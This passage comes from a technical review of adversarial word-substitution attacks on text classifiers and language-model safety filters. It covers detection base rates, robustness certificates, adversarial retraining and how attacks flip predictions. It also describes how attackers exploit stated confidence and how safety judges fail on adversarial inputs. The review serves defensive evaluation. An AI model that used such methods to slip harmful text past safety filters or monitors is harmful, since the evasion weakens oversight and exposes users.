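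Most tests use similar numbers of altered and unaltered texts, but a deployed filter may receive very few altered ones. Suppose an attack has altered 1% of 10,000 texts, and a detector catches 90% of altered texts and wrongly flags 5% of the others. It raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones, so only 90/585, or 15.4%, of its alarms are correct. In general, if p is the share of altered texts, r the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct alarms is

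rp / (rp + a(1 − p)).

With r = 90%, this gives:

| Share of texts altered | 10% false alarms | 5% false alarms | 2% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.0% | 94.7% | 97.8% |
| 10% | 50.0% | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 15.4% | 31.3% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 1.8% | 4.3% |

Yoo and colleagues set the false-alarm rate at 10% in their benchmark, and Yang and Li report about 2% for RAPID. When altered texts are rare, lowering this rate matters much more than catching more attacks. In the example with 1% altered, only 16.8% of alarms would be correct even if the detector caught every altered text. For half the alarms to be correct at a 90% detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.9%.

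Invalid flips further reduce the share of useful alarms. If 67.6% of the 90 detected texts kept their class, only about 61 of the 585 alarms would involve a real flip. Automatic repair could also introduce more errors than it fixes. At RAPID's false-alarm rate of 2%, a repair system could correct up to 90 predictions but might change up to 198 predictions on unaltered texts, most of which were already correct.

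One remedy is to combine evidence from several texts, such as messages from the same account. Suppose 1% of accounts alter all their messages and the others alter none. If the detector's errors are independent, the probability that an account is altering its messages rises from 15.4% after one flagged message to about 77% if the next message is also flagged.

### Adapting to unlabelled text

A detector can also learn from a group of unlabelled incoming texts. *Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) tested this on a different task, telling AI-written text from human writing. The labels in that task record who wrote a text, not whether an attack altered it, and the disguised texts were complete rewrites rather than small edits. The setting still resembles an attack, because the rewriting program used a detector's predictions to find a style that the detector would classify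 as human.

Their main method needs labelled human writing and an unlabelled batch that mixes human and AI-written text:

1. Train a classifier to separate the labelled human texts from the batch.
2. Use its scores to estimate what share of the batch is human.
3. Set aside that share of the batch, taking the texts that look most human, and treat the rest as AI-written.
4. Retrain the classifier and repeat.

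In principle, the method classifies all the known human texts as human, and as few texts in the batch as possible. This works if human and machine-generated texts are separable and the human texts in the batch resemble the labelled ones. Disguised texts made with the same prompt tend to share traits, which the classifier can learn from the batch even if no text looks suspicious on its own.

Pangram, a commercial detector, caught 96.0% of ordinary AI-written abstracts but only 27.0% of disguised ones. The adaptive detector caught 93.3% of the disguised text, but the two results aren't directly comparable because Pangram classified whole abstracts and the adaptive detector mainly classified single sentences. A fairer comparison uses two detectors built on the same small network. After three rounds in which the rewriting program adapted to each new detector, the adaptive detector caught 99%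 of AI-written sentences, while the one trained only on labels from earlier rounds caught 49.2%.

The adaptive detector's balanced accuracy in that last round was 94.4%, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 10% of human sentences. A false-alarm rate that high would be a serious problem wherever AI-written text is rare. Adapting the detector might also be harder when the texts it targets are rare. Ren and colleagues found that a fairly small amount of AI-written text in the batch was enough for this, but if attacks had altered 1% of a batch of 1,000 texts, the detector would have only ten examples to learn from, possibly from several attacks.

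Labels for ordinary text can also go out of date. Ren and colleagues trained a detector on human writing from 2010 and tested it on abstracts from later years, all from before AI writing was common so that they could be sure humans wrote them. The detector recognised 85.9% of human sentences from 2010 but 73.4% of those from 2020. A version that learned from labelled AI-written text and an unlabelled batch from each test year stayed at about 90%, but was worse at catching AI-written text.

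## What robustness tests built on these searches can show

Testers often use these searches to measure robustness. They attack some texts that the classifier gets right, then report the share of predictions that survived or the accuracy under attack. The argument from that number to a claim about the classifier has five steps:

1. The attack searched S(x), the allowed set of altered texts, within a limit on queries.
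2. It found flips for only a few texts.
3. The other texts have no flip in S(x).
4. S(x) covers the changes that the classifier will meet in use.
5. The classifier is robust.

When a search finds no flip, this shows that none exists among the allowed changes only if the search was complete, and few searches are. Even then, the result applies to real use only if the candidate sets and constraints allow the changes that people actually make, and if the classifier in use is still the one that the tester attacked.

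Missed flips and narrow candidate sets make a classifier look more robust than it is, while invalid flips make it look more fragile. These errors can cancel out, so a plausible score doesn't show that the test is sound.

### One classifier, several scores

The tests of BBA, the attack that predicts margins, show how much an incomplete search can miss. On AG News, PWWS flipped 57.1% of BERT's correct predictions, while BBA flipped 77.4% with the same candidate sets. PWWS therefore missed a flip in at least 20.3% of the correctly classified texts, nearly half of the 42.9% that a test with PWWS alone would have counted as robust. BBA doesn't try every combination either, so more flips may remain.

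Other published results show similar or larger shifts when the tester changes the attack and leaves the type of classifier alone:

| Change in the test | Classifier and data | Attack success rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altered version per text, then five | GPT-4o, emotions | 40.8% → 63.7% | Wang and colleagues |
| TextFooler with at most 100 queries, then 712 on average | BERT, IMDB | 7.1% → 99.1% | Liu and colleagues; Lee and colleagues |
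| One attack, then any of four | BERT and related models, SST-2 | 61–85% → 96–98% | Raina and Gales |
| Stricter rules on meaning and grammar | BERT, Yelp | 93.2% → 5.3% | Morris and colleagues |

The row on query limits combines results from two studies that trained BERT separately, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. However, 100 queries are usually too few for TextFooler even to rank the words in a review.

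A tester could report that either 6.8% or 94.7% of BERT's correct predictions on Yelp survived, and the true figure is between the two. An average such as ρ can also mislead, because an attacker can pick the word that works best.

### Old flips and familiar attacks

Running an attack is slow, so testers often save the altered texts and reuse them on later versions of a classifier. Suppose an operator retrains the toy classifier on "the plot is slight but pleasant". The weight of "slight" rises from −1.0 to −0.7, and that of "slim" falls from −0.5 to −1.0. The saved text now sums to 0.2 and gets the correct label, so the new version passes the test. But "the plot is slim but pleasant" now sums to −0.1 and gets the wrong label, and only a new search would find this error.

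Comparisons between models have the same problem. In the tests on linked scientific papers, word changes chosen to attack one text encoder worked poorly against others, but an attack aimed at those encoders might work much better.

Obadinma and Zhu (2025) compared reused texts with attacks aimed at the model in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*. They asked language models to state, as a percentage, how confident they were in each answer. On AdvGLUE, a public collection of altered texts, stated confidence in SST-2 labels fell by at most 5% compared with the original sentences. The largest drops were much bigger when they altered questions specifically to lower confidence. For example, Llama-3-8B's average on one set of questions fell from 83.6% to 61.4%. However, the two tests used different tasks, and their version of TextFooler lowered confidence by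 only 5.8 points on average.

A defence can also work well against one attack but poorly against another. In Le and colleagues' tests, input cleaning nearly stopped DeepWordBug, but ANTHRO's real misspellings still flipped most predictions. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would have made the cleaning look like a general solution.

Some defences hinder the search without removing any flips. If the toy classifier returned only its predicted class, the output would be "positive" after each individual swap, and TextFooler would have no basis for keeping any of them. The search would fail even though "slight but pleasant" would still flip the prediction. A tester can check for this problem by giving the attack more access than a real attacker would have.

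### Certificates

A certificate proves that no text in a stated set flips the prediction. For the toy classifier, the proof takes one line of arithmetic. Each word adds its weight to the sum, so the lowest possible sum comes from choosing the lowest weight available at each position:

worst-case sum = Σᵢ min {weight of w : w = wᵢ or w is in Cᵢ}

| Words that may change | "thin" position | "but" | "charming" position | Worst-case sum | Certified? |
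|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charming | −0.8 | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | yes |
| thin | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.5 | 0.4 | yes |
| both | −1.0 | −0.1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | no |

If only "charming" may change, the probability of a positive review can't fall below 0.525, so the prediction is certified. If both words may change, the worst-case sum is negative and the proof fails. For a 20-word sentence with ten candidate replacements per word, this calculation requires checking 220 weights, once each, instead of 6.7 × 10^20 texts.

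A certificate covers only the substitutions in its candidate sets. If the set for "charming" also contained "nice", with a weight of 0.8, the worst-case sum for changing that word alone would be −0.1, and there would be no certificate. A set can also be too broad. If it contains antonyms, the certificate proves that the prediction stays the same even when the meaning reverses.

Interval bound propagation (IBP) extends this calculation to neural networks. For each component of a word's embedding, it records the lowest and highest values among the word and its candidates. It then passes these ranges through the network. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it combines positive weights with the low ends of the ranges and negative weights with the high ends. It applies activation functions that never decrease directly to the two ends. IBP certifies the prediction if the correct class's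 lowest possible score is above every other class's highest.

These ranges can include inputs that no word produces. Suppose "pleasant" has the embedding (1, 0) and "delightful" has (0, 1), and the network adds the two components. Both words give 1, but each component ranges from 0 to 1, so the interval bound allows any total from 0 to 2. The error grows as more layers combine such ranges. A failed certificate therefore doesn't mean that a flip exists, though one does in the toy example.

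Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate. For a given set of allowed changes, true robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and the accuracy under any attack that makes only valid changes from that set. In Jones and colleagues' tests of typo encodings with balanced clusters, these two measurements were about two percentage points apart, so the attack missed flips on at most about 2% of the texts.

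Training a network to have tight intervals can lower its accuracy on unaltered text. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, list results for a bidirectional LSTM trained with interval bound propagation (IBP). On IMDB, IBP raised accuracy under particle-swarm search from 0.3% with standard training to 67.6%, but lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89.1% to 77.6%. On Yahoo! Answers, it lowered accuracy on unaltered text by 20 points.

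### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing makes many random variants of a text, classifies each one and returns the most common class. It needs only the predicted classes, so it can work with any type of model.

One version masks words at random. Suppose it keeps four words of a 20-word text in each variant, and 75% of the variants receive a positive label. Changing one word affects only the 20% of variants that keep it, so at least 55% must stay positive, whatever the new word is. That is still a majority, so the vote is certified against any one-word change, without a list of synonyms. Changing two words could affect 36.8% of the variants and leave only 38.2% positive, so the method can't certify the vote against two changes.

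In practice, the vote shares are estimates from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen probability, such as 99.9%. Every prediction also takes many runs of the classifier, and texts with most of their words masked are harder to classify.

Smoothing gives no guarantee for texts outside the certified set. Bouri and Saoud include three smoothing methods in a comparison of defences for BERT on IMDB. Under TextFooler, accuracy was 10.3% for undefended BERT, 9.5% with SAFER, 22.0% with RanMASK and 84.4% with Text-CRS. A method designed to provide certificates can therefore do no better than an undefended model when an attack makes changes it cannot certify.

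### Growth bounds

Bouri and Saoud propose a different bound, based on how steeply a network's outputs can change. A growth bound matrix M contains, for each output i and input component j, a number at least as large as the derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ can ever be in absolute value. If a perturbation changes each component by δⱼ, it follows from the mean value theorem that

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ|.

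In the toy classifier, let each word's embedding be its weight. The sum then changes by exactly as much as the embedding, so every entry of M is 1. The largest change to "charming" is 0.5, which leaves a sum of at least 0.1 and again certifies the prediction. The largest change to "thin" is 0.3, from swapping in "slim". If both words can change, the growth bound gives 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, while the interval bound gives −0.1. The growth bound is looser because it ignores the direction of each change, so it subtracts 0.3 for "slim" even though that swap makes the review more positive.

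The training method adds the sum of M's entries to the usual loss, with a weight that balances accuracy against sensitivity. Bouri and Saoud derived M for LSTMs, CNNs and S4, a model that processes text in order through a set of linear equations. The allowed set gives each word at most eight synonyms, which are its nearest neighbours within a distance of 0.5 among GloVe word vectors. Because these are ordinary word vectors, some neighbours may be antonyms.

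On IMDB, the method roughly halved the two-way LSTM's total sensitivity, from 96.5 to 45.3. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 89.6%, slightly above the 89.1% from standard training. Accuracy under attack was between 76.8% and 84.3%. An epoch of training took 25 seconds, compared with almost five minutes for IBP. S4 was harder to protect, and its accuracy ranged from 42.6% to 52.6% under three attacks.

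The 84.3% is the network's accuracy under particle-swarm search, although Bouri and Saoud describe it as certified robust accuracy. PWWS lowered the same network's accuracy to 76.8%. If 84.3% of the reviews had been certified against a set of changes that included the PWWS swaps, PWWS could not have lowered accuracy below 84.3%.

The derived bounds also do not cover the final prediction. For an LSTM, M covers a single step, which combines one word with the memory of earlier words. A change near the start of a review passes through all the later steps, so a certificate for the whole review would have to combine their bounds. For a CNN, M covers the features that the network extracts but not the layer that turns them into class scores. The BERT version leaves out more, because it uses BERT to produce the embeddings and bounds only the layers that follow. A single swap can change BERT's output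 for every word, and M does not limit the size of that change. This version's 90.6% accuracy under TextFooler, on a sample of 500 reviews, therefore measures only how well it resisted that attack.

A follow-up by Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *S-GBT*, also limits curvature, which is how quickly the derivatives themselves change. It adds a second term to the bound:

|Fᵢ(x + δ) − Fᵢ(x)| ≤ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ |δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ |δⱼ| |δₖ|

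where T bounds the second derivatives. Bouri and colleagues call the resulting certificates tighter. For any one network, though, the first term is already a valid bound, and adding a term that is never negative can only loosen it. A tighter bound would need the network's actual gradient at x in place of M. Penalising curvature might still produce a network that is harder to flip.

The reported gains also depend on a change in how the researchers counted. The 2026 tests included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack, while the 2025 figures beside them appear to count all texts. This explains how a CNN could score 90.7% under attack on Yahoo! Answers when its accuracy on unaltered text was 63.3%. Multiplying the two gives an estimate for all texts:

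| Accuracy under particle-swarm search | 2025 method, all texts | 2026 method, as reported | 2026 method, all texts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 84.3% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.3% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 67.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo! Answers, two-way LSTM | 68.6% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

The newer method does worse in all four cases and, by the same calculation, under PWWS and GeneticAttack. The main reason is its lower accuracy on unaltered text. The method covers only LSTMs and CNNs, and it has little effect on CNNs with the common ReLU activation, whose second derivative is zero almost everywhere.

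### What retraining on flips gains

Adversarial training is a simpler defence. The developer attacks the training texts, then trains the classifier on both the originals and the altered versions, which keep their original labels. Those labels are right only if the flips are valid. For example, training on "the acting is enthusiastic" with a negative label would teach the classifier a mistake.

Bouri and Saoud's comparison includes ATFL, which generates altered texts during training with a fast gradient-based synonym attack. The table shows accuracy with standard training and with ATFL:

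| | Unaltered text | PWWS | GeneticAttack | Particle swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 89.7 → 85.0% | 0.6 → 63.6% | 2.6 → 66.8% | 1.4 → 64.7% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 89.1 → 85.1% | 0.2 → 72.2% | 1.6 → 75.5% | 0.3 → 74.0% |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 72.6 → 72.5% | 6.8 → 62.5% | 7.2 → 63.1% | 4.9 → 62.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers, two-way LSTM | 74.7 → 73.6% | 12.2 → 61.7% | 9.6 → 60.8% | 6.5 → 60.3% |

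These gains are large, and they extend to three attacks that ATFL did not train on. But all three replace words with similar words, so the results don't show whether the training would help against misspellings or paraphrases.

Gains for BERT were smaller. On IMDB, MixADA, which trains on altered texts and blends of examples, raised accuracy under TextFooler from 10.3% to 19.0%. FreeLB++, which perturbs the embeddings during training, raised it to 45.3%. Neither method lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by more than 0.2 points. The BERT tests used TextFooler's default settings instead of the limit of eight neighbours, so the smaller gains may come partly from a larger set of allowed substitutions.

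Retraining seems most effective when the same program makes the training and test examples, as SSAT did for the voice-assistant requests.

The other main drawback is time. Attacking all 25,000 IMDB training reviews once would take five days at TextFooler's measured speed of about 17 seconds per review, or about 42 hours with the faster A2T. The developer has to repeat the attack after retraining, because new changes may flip the retrained classifier's predictions.

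A benchmark for Bangla, a language with more than 230 million speakers, shows why a test of retraining needs results from before the training. Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, retrained five language models on four sentiment datasets with paraphrases, with back-translations (texts translated into English and back), or with altered texts from all their attacks. The table gives the average success rates of five attacks after each kind of retraining:

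| Attack in the test | Trained on paraphrases | Trained on back-translations | Trained on all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 16.4% | 15.4% | 14.1% |
| Back-translation | 22.9% | 20.9% | 20.7% |
| Single-word swap | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| TextFooler | 33.5% | 32.0% | 30.9% |
| BAE | 56.2% | 54.8% | 51.7% |

Training on all the attacks gave the lowest attack success rates, apart from one tie, but the differences were small. The choice of model mattered more. The BAE attack succeeded 40.2% of the time against MuRIL, a model for Indian languages, and 64.2% of the time against BanglishBERT.

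The benchmark has no matching results for the models before retraining, so it can't show how much retraining helped. In the nearest comparison, a separate test of one undefended BanglaBERT, paraphrases flipped the model's prediction about 13% of the time and back-translations flipped it 14% to 18% of the time. For the retrained BanglaBERTs, the average rates were 16.3% for paraphrases and 23.4% for back-translations. The datasets differ, so the higher rates don't mean that retraining did harm, but the comparison gives no sign that it helped against these two attacks.

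Ahmed and colleagues used a single random seed throughout and had no one check whether the altered texts kept their meaning. They acknowledge that one of their examples of a successful paraphrase changed the meaning. The rates for paraphrases are also low partly because the attack tries only one rewrite per text.

### Language models as classifiers and filters

Many operators now classify text by giving a large language model a list of labels or asking it whether a message breaks a rule. Word changes can flip these predictions, as they can with models like BERT. SEP-Attack and TDOA did this on several models, including GPT-4.1. But scores measured on BERT don't predict how often a particular large language model will fail.

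Obadinma and Zhu's study of stated confidence gives further evidence, although it mainly covers question answering. Their versions of TextFooler and TextBugger rank words by how much deleting each one lowers the model's stated confidence. A third attack randomly swaps, replaces or removes words. The attacks are meant to lower confidence, but they often change the answer too.

Random word edits changed 42.0% of originally correct answers on average for Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo. For larger models, the figures depended on the attack:

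| Correct answers changed | Random word edits | TextBugger version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 26.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 25.0% |

GPT-4o appears twice as robust as Llama-3-70B under one attack and half as robust under the other, so a test that uses only one attack could rank either model first.

Not all of these changes are flips. Removing a word can make a question unanswerable or change its correct answer. Some of the prompting methods also sample several answers, so a model may change its answer even if the question stays the same. Obadinma and Zhu report that attacks changed up to 100% of correct answers. One setting that reached 100% was Llama-3-8B on TruthfulQA with step-by-step reasoning, where the percentages are consistent with only seven correct answers to change among 200 questions.

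An operator who hides the class probabilities may still let users ask the model how sure it is, and an attacker can use that stated confidence as a rough substitute. The signal is weak when the model repeats the same round numbers. With a prompt that asked only for an answer and a confidence, the TextFooler version lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's confidence on just 3.5% of TruthfulQA questions.

The instructions given to a language model are part of the classifier too. When Obadinma and Zhu made random word edits to the system prompt, which tells the model how to respond, 46.0% of correct answers changed on average. Editing the worked example in the prompt changed 54.6%. Anyone who rewords the instructions should therefore treat the result as a new classifier and repeat the robustness test.

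The safety filter errors that matter most to an attacker are harmful texts labeled harmless. An overall success rate mixes these with harmless texts labeled harmful. Attackers can also rewrite the whole message, so a filter that resists synonym swaps may still fail. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that safety judges performed near chance on adversarial cases, which is more relevant to safety filters than any score for film reviews. The named models in these figures were all released no later than GPT-4.1 (April 2025), so the figures may not hold for newer models.

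### What a test report should state

A reader can interpret a robustness score only with enough detail to reconstruct the test. A report should therefore give:

- The exact version of the target classifier, including its decision threshold, any cleaning of the input and, for a language model, the full prompt and sampling settings.
- The number of texts, how the tester chose them, and the accuracy before the attack. Even an attack that would flip 1.5% of all texts has about a 5% chance of flipping none in a random sample of 200.
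- The allowed set, with the source of the candidates, every constraint and its threshold, and the maximum number of changes.
- The search method, the attacker's access, the query limit and the average number of queries used. Results at several limits show whether the success rate is still rising.
- Whether the attack ran afresh on this version or the tester reused old altered texts.
- How many flips people checked, what question they answered, and what share they accepted as valid.
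- Which attacks the developers used to build or train the defence, and which they kept for the test.
- For a language model, how often the prediction changes when the same unaltered text goes in twice.
- For a certificate, the set it covers, the share of texts that are both correct and certified, and the probability of error if the method relies on sampling.
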